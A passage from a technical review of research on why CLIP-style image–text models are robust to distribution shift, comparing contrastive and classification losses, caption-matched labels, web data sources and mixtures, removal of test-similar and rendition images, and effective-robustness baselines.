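All four models trained with contrastive losses that compare images with images showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues had already found that contrastive training on ImageNet with class-name templates gives no robustness either. A contrastive loss is therefore not enough by itself to make a model robust.

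The test is weaker than it looks because these encoders cannot classify images without a classifier trained on labelled images, presumably ImageNet's in this case. Such training removed most of the effective robustness of even OpenAI's CLIP, so it could also have hidden much of any robustness the encoders gained from contrastive pretraining.

Other studies found advantages for contrastive learning, but mostly under different kinds of shift. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) found that contrastive models were generally more robust than supervised ones when the test data were corrupted, for example by changing pixel intensities or shuffling image patches. When the pretraining data were corrupted, contrastive learning was vulnerable to both changes. Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to artificial changes often does not carry over to natural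 shifts, so these results are weak evidence of robustness on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet.

*An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) compared encoders pretrained on ImageNet with and without labels. Pretraining without labels clearly helped on Waterbirds, where backgrounds give misleading clues about the species, and on a set of satellite images. With vision transformers, it helped little on wildlife camera photographs or on DomainNet, which mixes photographs with drawings and paintings. DomainNet is the closest of these to ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the lack of a clear benefit there fits Fang and colleagues' result.

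None of these experiments tests the contrast between pictures and text on web data, which OpenAI's CLIP learned from. Liu and colleagues came closer by replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's, which scores each image–text pair separately instead of picking the right text from a list. On 10 million web pictures, this lowered average accuracy on questions about images only from 41.4% to 40.8%. They did not report robustness for this variant.

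### The exception of masked autoencoders

Fang and colleagues also evaluated masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing pictures with random patches missing rather than by comparing two views of a picture or a picture with a text. When pretrained on ImageNet, these models had higher effective robustness than the contrastive models, though much lower than OpenAI's CLIP. Fang and colleagues did not determine the reason.

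This exception shows that the training method can affect robustness somewhat even when the training images come from ImageNet. It is also evidence against the contrastive loss as the explanation, since the most robust of these image-only models don't use one.

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that after fine-tuning on ImageNet, its largest type of network scored 68.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with 33.1% for a supervised counterpart. Much of this difference may reflect higher general accuracy, because scores on ImageNet-A rise steeply with ImageNet accuracy above the level of a ResNet-50. A lead of just over four points on ImageNet would account for the whole 35-point difference.

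The network architecture may explain part of the remaining advantage. Masked autoencoders are vision transformers, while the original SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV models are ResNets. Changing only the network changed the ImageNet-Captions classifiers' results by two or three points on some shifted sets. The final training step may differ too, since masked autoencoders do relatively poorly with linear probes and are usually fine-tuned in full. A fair comparison would use the same transformer and fine-tuning for supervised, contrastive and masked training.

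## Other image sources and higher accuracy

Fang and colleagues compared the two losses on Flickr pictures, and most of their models had low accuracy. In 2022, Feuer and colleagues objected that the result might change with other pictures or better models. They trained CLIP-style models and classifiers on three web collections and found that neither kind did better under distribution shift on all three. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), Feuer, Joshi and colleagues presented a dataset of 100 classes on which both losses can produce accurate models.

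### Extending a line to higher accuracy

Fang and colleagues' caption-trained models were at best half as accurate on ImageNet as OpenAI's CLIP, so applying their result to CLIP means extending a trend. On the logit scale, the fitted lines have the form

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is accuracy on ImageNet and $s$ is accuracy on a shifted set. Two kinds of training can agree at one accuracy and still have different slopes $b$. Suppose that classifiers and CLIP-style models both reach $s = 20\%$ at $p = 30\%$, but the slope is 1 for classifiers and 1.3 for CLIP-style models. At $p = 76\%$, the classifiers would score 65% on the shifted set and the CLIP-style models 77%. A comparison at 30% would miss this difference completely. Fang and colleagues' training subsets give some information about the slope for caption-trained models, but only between 11% and 32% on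 ImageNet.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that such lines are reliable across accuracy levels only if the architecture, loss, training data, labelling method and evaluation stay the same. In a plot of nearly 1,000 models, they found that the most accurate classifiers did better under shift than the straight line predicted, and came close to CLIP-style models. But the plot combines models trained on very different datasets, so the bend may come from the training images rather than the loss. Feuer and colleagues' objection also applies mainly to free text, since Fang and colleagues' template-trained model had matched CLIP's ImageNet accuracy without matching its robustness.

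### Turning captions into labels

Like Fang and colleagues, Feuer and colleagues trained their classifiers on caption-matched labels. They looked up the words and short phrases of each caption in a list of terms for the classes, and tried three rules for captions that match more than one class:

- Strict matching discards the picture. Fang and colleagues had used this rule.
- Single-class matching takes the first class that occurs in the caption and ignores the others.
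- Multi-class matching gives the picture all the matching classes, up to 25.

For example, a caption contains the words "elephant" and "zoo", which are both on the list. Strict matching discards the picture, single-class matching labels it "elephant", and multi-class matching gives it both labels.

Feuer and colleagues could check these labels on ImageNet-100 and OpenImages-100, two 100-class datasets labelled by people. The text for both comes from Flickr, and the figures below use the same list of terms for both.

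| Image set | Correct labels, strict (%) | Correct labels, single-class (%) | Correct labels, multi-class (%) | Share of all images correctly labelled, best rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 90 | 87 | 69 | 79 |
| OpenImages-100 | 46 | 48 | 40 | 8 |

The difference probably comes from how people chose the pictures. ImageNet's makers searched for each class by name, whereas OpenImages labellers described pictures that nobody had selected for particular classes. YFCC resembles OpenImages in this respect, so its caption-matched labels may also be poor. LAION should be cleaner, because its makers used a CLIP model to discard pairs whose text did not fit the picture.

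Classifiers are sensitive to such errors. Caption-matched labels for ImageNet-100 were 89% correct. Replacing the human labels with them lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 71.4%, with the same number of images. Labels from an OpenAI CLIP model were correct about as often (90%) but lowered accuracy only to 77.8%, so the kind of error evidently matters as well as the number.

### Results on YFCC, LAION and CC-12M

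All models in this comparison use a ResNet-50 image encoder. The average shift accuracy covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. Feuer and colleagues report the following results on YFCC, but their appendix gives lower averages for some of the same runs.

| Training | How they chose the images | Images | ImageNet (%) | Average shift accuracy, main text (%) | Average shift accuracy, appendix (%) |
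|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style | at random | 2.0 million | 11.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| CLIP-style | strict matching, standard terms | 2.3 million | 14.8 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Classification | strict matching, standard terms | 2.3 million | 12.4 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| CLIP-style | strict matching, their own terms | 2.2 million | 16.7 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| Classification | strict matching, their own terms | 2.2 million | 15.1 | 8.4 | 6.5 |

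The CLIP-style model does better than the classifier in either version. The appendix averages are more trustworthy, because they agree with the scores listed for the four test sets. (The appendix also gives slightly different ImageNet accuracies, by up to half a point.)

YFCC was the collection on which Feuer and colleagues found classifiers always less robust. On LAION-15M, a set of about 14 million web pictures with the descriptions that websites attach to them, and on CC-12M, a Google collection made for training captioning models, they found classifiers sometimes more robust. The appendix contains six pairs in which the two kinds of model had equal numbers of images and the same matching rule:

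| Source | Images | Matching | CLIP-style: ImageNet (%) | CLIP-style: average shift (%) | Classifier: ImageNet (%) | Classifier: average shift (%) | Classifier's lead under shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 2.2 million | strict | 16.5 | 7.6 | 14.8 | 6.5 | −1.1 |
| YFCC | 2.3 million | strict | 14.3 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 5.1 | −2.0 |
| YFCC | 3.1 million | multi-class | 20.2 | 9.8 | 16.4 | 7.8 | −2.0 |
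| YFCC | 3.9 million | multi-class | 23.8 | 12.0 | 20.8 | 8.0 | −4.0 |
| LAION | 2.6 million | single-class | 33.2 | 24.2 | 31.3 | 21.6 | −2.6 |
| CC-12M | 2.4 million | single-class | 18.9 | 15.8 | 21.1 | 17.0 | +1.2 |

Only the CC-12M classifier beats its CLIP-style counterpart. On LAION, the classifiers' advantage comes from larger runs. A classifier trained on 8 million matched pictures averaged 28.6% under shift, while a CLIP-style model trained on 13.7 million unfiltered pairs averaged 25.7%. Their ImageNet accuracies were similar (34.2% and 35.1%). The two models learned from different pictures. Feuer and colleagues found a match for only about 20% of LAION captions, so the 8 million labelled pictures must come from a pool of roughly 40 million. The comparison shows that a classifier can be as robust as a CLIP-style model trained on LAION, but it does not isolate the effect of the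 loss.

### An interaction between loss and images

Switching from CLIP-style to classification training lowers average shift accuracy on YFCC and raises it on CC-12M. The loss and the image collection therefore interact statistically: the effect of the loss depends on the collection, so a comparison on a single one, such as ImageNet-Captions, cannot establish that effect in general. The results also contradict a broad claim that the loss does not matter.

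But in each of the six pairs, the model with higher average shift accuracy is also more accurate on ImageNet, so its lead does not by itself show greater effective robustness. Interpolating between models of known accuracy, as before, removes much of the difference. For YFCC, the reference points are CLIP-style models trained on 2 million random pairs, 4 million random pairs (19.1% on ImageNet, 9.0% under shift) and the full set (32.4% and 17.8%). At equal ImageNet accuracy, the four classifiers differ from this CLIP-style trend by −0.6, −0.4, +0.1 and −2.1 points. On CC-12M, a CLIP-style model trained on the full 9.7 million pairs scores 24.5% on ImageNet and 21.4% under shift. Interpolating between it and the smaller CLIP-style model puts the classifier, which had the higher average shift accuracy in its pair, about 1.0 point below the trend.

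The interaction is therefore clearer in accuracy than in robustness. Classification gets more accuracy from CC-12M's images than CLIP-style training does, but less from YFCC's. After the correction, the differences in robustness between the losses are small and mostly favour CLIP-style training. Each difference comes from a single run, so none is reliable.

The same calculation changes how to interpret a result from Feuer and colleagues, who report that the method of matching captions to ImageNet classes can alone change robustness by as much as 20%, with the loss and the number of images held constant. On YFCC, all four CLIP-style models trained on matched pictures lie within half a point of the trend for random subsets. Matching therefore made these models more accurate, but no more robust than expected from their accuracy.

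The source of the images has a much larger effect. The CC-12M classifier and the largest YFCC classifier have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 21.1% and 20.8%, but their average accuracies under shift are 17.0% and 8.0%. Of two CLIP-style models with about 24% ImageNet accuracy, the one trained on CC-12M scores 21.4% under shift and the one trained on YFCC scores 12.0%. The gap is about 9 points with both losses, which supports Fang and colleagues' main conclusion with images they had not used.

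Captions can teach a model about ImageNet classes even when they contain none of the terms used to label those classes. Feuer and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on 10 million YFCC pairs whose captions contained none of their ImageNet terms. A classifier would have had no training images, but this model reached 12.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 6.9% under shift. In the later work, they found that the same kind of model recognised 32.9% of pictures from 100 varied classes but only 3.4% from 100 dog breeds, so most of what it learned separated broad categories.

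### A dataset for more accurate models

The 100-class dataset of 2023 is called JANuS (Joint Annotations and Names Set). It has the same four parts as CaptionNet, the dataset that accompanied the 2022 experiments, and each part has both labels and captions:

| Part | Images | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 124,000 | people |
| OpenImages-100 | 135,000 | people |
| LAION-100 | 454,000 | caption matching or another model |
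| YFCC-100 | 375,000 | caption matching or another model |

ImageNet-100 starts from 100 classes of ImageNet-Captions. To balance the classes, Feuer and colleagues added more than 50,000 Flickr photographs and checked each downloaded picture themselves. Of the 1,000 pictures found for "African elephant", 885 showed one, but of the 1,000 found for "parking meter", only 377 were usable.

JANuS has only 100 classes, which makes the task much easier, so high accuracy on it does not mean the same as high accuracy on ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 scores 59.9% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and averages 43.1% under shift. When Feuer and colleagues divided the classes into ten groups of 100 and had the model choose only among the classes in one group at a time, its average accuracy rose to 85.2% on ImageNet and 71.8% under shift.

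With text made from class names, the contrastive and classification losses give similar results on ImageNet-100. A CLIP-style model reached 83.7% accuracy and averaged 42.5% under shift, while the classifier reached 87.0% and 42.4%. On OpenImages-100, the CLIP-style model was slightly ahead, with 69.4% accuracy and an average of 39.9% under shift, against 66.7% and 36.7% for the classifier. These results are consistent with Fang and colleagues' template experiments and show no large benefit from the contrastive loss at higher accuracy.

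Free text is harder to test this way because models trained on it are still less accurate. The best evidence comes from two of the 2022 runs on ImageNet-100, in which Feuer and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on the full Flickr captions and a classifier on labels matched from the titles.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100 test (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average shift accuracy (%) |
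|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style, Flickr captions | 57.4 | 47.4 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 8.5 | 21.7 |
| Classification, title-matched labels | 57.9 | 47.0 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 21.4 |

The two models are almost equally accurate and robust, although the classifier used only the pictures with a matching title, about half of the set. This supports the original same-image result at a higher accuracy than Fang and colleagues' caption-trained models reached, but on a task with a tenth as many classes.

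The interaction reappears when the training set includes pictures of other classes. Feuer and colleagues added 3.9 million caption-matched YFCC pictures to ImageNet-100, most of them from the 900 classes that the test leaves out. The CLIP-style model's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.8%, and its accuracy under shift rose from 21.7% to 32.7%. When they added the same pictures with matched labels to the training set of the classifier trained on human labels, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 55.3%, and its accuracy under shift fell from 33.3% to 17.9%. The runs with extra pictures lasted 64 epochs instead of 256, which may have contributed to the classifier's decline, but the CLIP-style model improved under the same limit.

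Training settings probably affected other 2022 results too. In those experiments, classifiers trained only on LAION-100 or YFCC-100 learned nothing, and the same was true of one trained on caption-matched OpenImages labels. In 2023, after a systematic search for better settings, a classifier trained on OpenImages labels of the same kind reached 36.9%. The 2022 failures are therefore weak evidence about the loss.

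### 2.4 million images against 400 million

In 2023, Feuer and colleagues claimed that a ResNet-50 classifier trained on 2.4 million images has about the same accuracy and robustness as OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The table shows their progress toward this result as they added image sources. The last row gives the 2022 figures for OpenAI's CLIP on the 100 classes, but does not name the image encoder.

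| Training images | Number | ImageNet-100 test (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average shift accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 124,000 | 87.0 | 79.1 | 37.8 | 37.3 | 15.3 | 42.4 |
| ImageNet-100 and OpenImages-100 | 259,000 | 90.4 | 82.9 | 51.5 | 48.9 | 21.3 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-100 and LAION-100 | 578,000 | 90.1 | 82.7 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 20.1 | 57.0 |
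| All of JANuS | 1.1 million | 90.8 | 86.3 | 73.1 | 67.8 | 35.0 | 65.6 |
| JANuS and more YFCC pictures | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 87.7 | 78.0 | 70.0 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 90.0 | 86.7 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 48.2 | 70.7 |

The classifiers in the second to fourth rows share a loss and an architecture, and all three score between 90% and 91% on the ordinary test. Their average shift accuracy still rises from 51.2% to 65.6%, so general accuracy cannot explain the increase. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, which is slightly larger than JANuS, was more accurate on the same 100 classes (95.6%) but averaged only 50.5% under shift. These results strongly support, at high accuracy, the view that the source of the images matters more than their total number. The comparison with ImageNet is not perfectly matched, because JANuS has many more pictures of the tested classes.

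The classifier is harder to compare with OpenAI's CLIP. It learned exactly the 100 classes in the test and cannot name anything else, whereas CLIP learned from text on all subjects and received the class names only at test time. The classifier may need less data largely because it lacks that generality. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the test also covers only 35 of the 100 classes.

The classifier relies on more data than the 2.4 million pictures. According to the detailed results, it was trained with labels from an OpenAI CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 image encoder, which had itself learned from 400 million pairs. The makers of LAION had also used CLIP to select its pictures. The classifier therefore depends indirectly on large-scale training, even though it appears to make such training unnecessary.

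Labels produced by CLIP do not seem to transfer robustness by themselves. A classifier trained on ImageNet-100 with these labels scored 81.3% and averaged 36.3% under shift. This was worse than with human labels and about the same as with caption-matched labels on the same number of images (80.1% and 35.1%). CLIP's labels probably help by making varied web pictures usable for classification. Feuer and colleagues trained a classifier on all of JANuS, using a vision network called a Swin transformer to label the unlabelled pictures. It averaged 65.5%, close to the table's fourth row. With caption-matched labels instead, the average was 59.4%. Accurate labels therefore matter, but even the noisier caption-matched labels give a much more robust classifier than ImageNet-100 alone.

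The captions also helped to select the web images, since LAION-100 and YFCC-100 contain only images whose text mentions one of the 100 classes. The classifier therefore benefits from language even before training. This fits the indirect role that Fang and colleagues gave to text, as a way to find suitable images. The results do not show that a classifier could be as robust if its training images were collected without text.

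The architecture also had a substantial effect. On the same 2.4 million images and labels, a small vision transformer scored 87.8% and averaged 57.6% under shift, compared with 92.7% and 70.2% for the ResNet-50. Some of the gap under shift reflects the transformer's lower accuracy without shift, but training images alone do not determine accuracy under shift.

Feuer and colleagues also compared more than 650 publicly available models. Among those trained on fewer than 400 million images, CLIP-style models had a reliable advantage on the 100 varied classes of JANuS, but not on the 1,000 ImageNet classes or on 100 dog breeds. Ambiguous names may be part of the reason. OpenAI's list of ImageNet class names, for example, contains "missile" and "sunglasses" twice each, and a model that classifies by text cannot tell identical names apart. CLIP-style models might have an advantage above 400 million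 images, but the largest classifiers in the collection had only half as much training data as the largest CLIP-style models, and the two groups shared few architectural features.

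## Which property of the training images produces the gain

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a more diverse training distribution, but their experiments do not test the effect of diversity. Although YFCC has a different distribution from ImageNet and is probably more diverse, they did not measure the diversity of either dataset or change it while keeping other properties fixed.

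Adding a million sketches to a set of photographs makes the set more diverse, but also more similar to ImageNet-Sketch. If diversity itself makes models robust, accuracy should also improve under shifts unrelated to sketches, such as ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints. If the gain comes from resemblance to the test images, it should be mostly confined to drawings. Part of the gain could also be an artefact of measuring robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy.

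### Six web sources and their mixtures

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to six sources of image–text pairs. For each source, they trained CLIP-style models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, varying the number of pairs and the training length to obtain a line.

| Source | Origin | Pairs (millions) | Shifts on which it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
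| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 | none |
| LAION | web pages collected by Common Crawl | 15.5 | ImageNet-R |
| CC-12M | unspecified web pages | 9.6 | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 | ObjectNet |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 | none |
| Shutterstock | a stock-picture site | 15.5 | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |

No source was best on every shift, and on ImageNetV2 models trained on all six fell on the same line. This suggests that robustness depends on how closely the training images resemble the test images. Nguyen and colleagues' random examples from Shutterstock include vector drawings and icons, which may explain its lead on sketches. RedCaps comes from 350 hand-picked Reddit forums that mostly contain photographs, which may resemble ObjectNet's pictures of everyday objects. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure either resemblance.

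Models trained on 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION fell on a line between the lines for models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the smaller mixture. Changing the proportions while keeping the total at 15 million moved the line smoothly from one source's position to the other's. Models trained on a mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, were less robust on each shift than models trained on the best single source for that shift.

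This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a variety of sources produces robustness, since the six-source mixture should then have done best. A mixture can still be sensible for someone who does not know which shift to expect, because it does better than the weakest source on every shift. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more pairs from the better ones.

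The same dilution occurred without any text. Nguyen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, a related set that adds shrunken ImageNet pictures, each with 50,000 training images in total. These models also fell between the trend lines for models trained on each source alone. An equally weighted average of the outputs of two separately trained models was about as robust as one model trained on an equal mixture. Averaging can therefore help predict how a new source would affect robustness, with less compute than retraining on all the data.

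### Why a mixture might dilute robustness

Nguyen and colleagues explain the result with a simplified classification problem. There are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each picture is a vector

$$x = y\,\theta + \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert}{\rho}\,z$$

where $\theta$ is the direction that separates the classes in a given source, $z$ is random noise and $\rho$ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A linear classifier trained on $n$ such pictures points along $\theta$, apart from a random error that shrinks as $n$ grows. Two test sets have their own directions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and their own signal strengths $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. If the number of dimensions $d$ grows in proportion to $n$, with $n/d$ approaching $\alpha^2$, accuracy on test set $k$ approaches

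$$\Phi\!\left(\cos(\theta_k,\theta)\,\frac{\rho_k\,\rho\,\alpha}{\xi}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\xi$ describes how much randomness the training algorithm adds. On the probit scale, which undoes $\Phi$, the two accuracies therefore lie on a line through the point for random guessing, with slope

$$\frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}$$

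The amount of data, the training algorithm and the training set's own $\rho$ all cancel out of the slope, and only the direction of the training source changes it. More data moves a model along the line, as Taori and colleagues had observed with subsets of ImageNet. Only $\rho$ describes how widely a source's pictures scatter around their class, so in this model variety within a source affects accuracy but not robustness.

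Combining two sources makes the classifier point along a weighted average of their directions, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the resulting slope falls between the two original slopes. For example, if the second test direction is at 60° to the first and the signal strengths are equal, a source pointing along the first test direction gives a slope of 0.5, and a source at 30°, halfway between the tests, gives a slope of 1. An equal mixture of these sources points at 15° and gives a slope of 0.73, provided their direction vectors have the same length. When all three classifiers score 76% on the first test, they score 64%, 76% and 70% on the second.

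The proof relies on a linear classifier having only one direction, which has to be a compromise between sources. A deep network can learn some features for photographs and others for drawings, so the theory shows how dilution can arise but not that it must arise in CLIP.

The same theory suggests that filtering can help if the filter favours pictures that agree with a more robust classifier, because the training direction then moves towards that classifier. LAION used a similar filter, which discarded pairs whose image and text had a CLIP similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues present this only as a candidate explanation, because nobody had checked whether OpenAI's CLIP is more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered web pages.

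### Removing the pictures closest to the tests

If resemblance to the test images produces the gain, removing the most similar training images should eliminate it. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this on LAION-400M in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They first removed duplicates and near-duplicates within the dataset, which left about 200 million pairs and hardly affected accuracy. They measured similarity by the angle between image vectors from a trained CLIP model, a measure that reflects both content and style.

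A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised sketches more often when they resembled its training pictures. It recognised 35% of the sketches with no similar training picture and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training set. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that had one in ImageNet. The correlation could have another cause, since common, easily drawn objects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore also retrained the model.

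They used ImageNet to decide what to remove. For each test picture $t$, they found the similarity of the closest ImageNet training picture,

$$s^*(t)=\max_{x\,\in\,\mathrm{ImageNet}} s(t,x)$$

and deleted every LAION picture whose similarity to $t$ exceeded $s^*(t)$. The remaining collection is no closer to any test picture than ImageNet is. They also added ImageNet's own training pictures with template captions, so that both collections have the same distance to the test set. All the models below use a ViT-B/32 image encoder and 32 epochs of training.

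| Pictures removed from LAION plus ImageNet | Number removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Close to ObjectNet | 0.3 | 68.8 | 50.1 | 72.8 | 43.7 |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

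Removing the pictures closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered the model's accuracy on that dataset by 5.4 points. An ordinary classifier with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to recognise only about 14% of the sketches, so the model still led by about 30 points. The close matches account for roughly 15% of the original lead. The pattern was the same without the added ImageNet pictures, with accuracy falling from 48.6% to 43.2%.

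Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP learns features that generalise better because its training set is large and diverse. Their experiment rules out close matches as the main cause, but it does not test scale or diversity separately. They also noted that removing sketches of dogs leaves sketches of other animals in the training set. According to an appendix, 8.9 million LAION pictures still came within 10% of the similarity limit for ImageNet-Sketch after the removal, compared with 131,000 ImageNet pictures.

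### Training on photographs alone

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same research group, removed a whole style of image from the training data. It divided LAION into natural pictures, which are photographs or realistic images that preserve fine texture, and renditions, which are drawings, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture. A third category, "ambiguous", includes collages, tattoos on a visible hand and pictures that are mainly text.

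One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues used 13,000 of them to train classifiers to recognise a picture's style. They chose one classifier for natural pictures and one for renditions, and set each threshold so that 98% of the pictures it selected from a validation set were correctly classified. Applying the classifiers to the 200 million LAION pictures produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The strict thresholds left most of LAION in neither set.

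They then trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 encoder on four sets of 57 million pairs. In two of the sets, renditions replaced some natural pictures, and another set was a random sample of LAION. The first average below covers five test sets of photographs, including ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The second covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets of paintings, clip art, sketches and similar pictures from DomainNet.

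| Training set | Natural test sets (%) | Rendition test sets (%) | Rendition test sets after cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6 | 40.7 | 39.6 |

"Cleaning" a test set means removing pictures that the style classifiers did not confidently identify as renditions. This makes a difference because the standard sets include pictures that are not clearly renditions. Among 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-R, for example, the researchers labelled 119 as ambiguous and 22 as natural.

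Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by almost half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changes. The second row gives the cleanest comparison, because a random LAION sample contains many ambiguous pictures as well as renditions, and LAION-Natural excludes both. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions restored all of the lost accuracy.

On most cleaned test sets of renditions, the model trained on natural pictures was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on an equally large random sample. The ratio changed little as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that, without renditions in its training data, CLIP's performance on them drops to a level similar to that of ImageNet models.

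The two studies are consistent because the first left roughly three quarters of the clear renditions in the training set. In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their style classifiers to the 2023 collection from which they had removed pictures close to any of the six test sets. At least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, or about 12 million, were renditions, compared with at least 7.9%, or about 16 million, before the removal. CLIP needs training pictures in a similar style to the test sketches, but not close matches to them. Learning from other sketches seems to be enough for it to recognise many new ones.

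The dilution that Nguyen and colleagues found also does little harm here. In the second row of the table, 23% of the training pictures are renditions, yet accuracy on photographs is no lower than with photographs alone. With the total size held fixed, mixtures with one to three photographs per rendition gave the best overall results, according to the paper's text, though the caption of the corresponding plot reverses the ratio. Photographs also helped somewhat with renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

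Given these results, "more diverse" is too vague an explanation. A web collection is more diverse than ImageNet in the sense that it contains more styles. Under the strict threshold, only 0.4% of ImageNet images are classified as renditions. But models trained on a web collection do better on drawings largely because the collection contains drawings. To show that diversity itself helps, an experiment would have to add some styles to the training data and test on others. Later work that adds visual styles to ImageNet-Captions in a controlled way comes closer to this.

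Renditions do not explain the gains on photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A taken together, models trained on LAION-Natural had the same effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION samples. Close matches do not explain ObjectNet either, since removing them changed accuracy there by only 0.3 points. The variety of the photographs could explain the large lead of OpenAI's CLIP on ObjectNet, but neither study varied it.

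### Is ImageNet a fair reference?

Effective robustness is measured relative to ImageNet accuracy. The ImageNet test set is in-distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet, meaning that it resembles the training data, but it is already a shifted test for a model trained on web pictures. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this asymmetry can make a web-trained model appear more robust. The ImageNet model has an advantage over the web-trained model on the ImageNet test set because of its training data, and it loses that advantage on the shifted test.

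Which models appear more robust can depend on the test set used as the reference. One experiment compared ImageNet models with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, measuring both on ImageNetV2. It used ImageNet as one reference and a test set built from held-out YFCC pictures, with labels from caption matching, as the other. When ImageNet accuracy was on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models lay above the ImageNet models over most of the range. When YFCC accuracy was on that axis, the order was mostly reversed, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust.

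In the 2023 removal study, adding 1.1 million ImageNet pictures to LAION similarly helped most on ImageNet, where accuracy rose by 6.5 points, and on ImageNetV2, where it rose by 5.5. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.3 on ImageNet-R, and it fell by 0.8 on ObjectNet. Relative to its ImageNet accuracy, the model became less robust on ObjectNet, mainly because its ImageNet accuracy had risen.

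Shi and colleagues therefore predict accuracy under shift from two reference tests, one for each training distribution. If a model scores $x$ on the first and $y$ on the second, the baseline is

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

where expit converts a value on the logit scale back into an accuracy, and the weights $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ come from a least-squares fit. Effective robustness is then

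$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f),\mathrm{acc}_2(f)\big)$$

The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. More than two training distributions would need further terms and many more trained models.

As an invented example, let $w_x=w_y=0.5$ and $b=0$, and take two models that both score 30% on ImageNet. The model trained on ImageNet scores 15% on the web reference, and the model trained on web pictures scores 40%. The baseline predicts 22.5% under shift for the first and 35% for the second. If both models achieve these scores, neither has any effective robustness. A comparison based on ImageNet accuracy alone would make the web-trained model seem 12.5 points more robust.

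Shi and colleagues fitted such planes to 103 models to compare ImageNet with YFCC, and to 107 to compare ImageNet with LAION. Both groups included models trained on mixtures of the two sources. Because the fits use all the models together, ImageNet models get negative values under the single-reference measure. The table therefore gives the difference in average effective robustness between the web-trained CLIP models and the ImageNet models, calculated from Shi and colleagues' results.

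| Test set | YFCC, one reference (points) | YFCC, two references (points) | LAION, one reference (points) | LAION, two references (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
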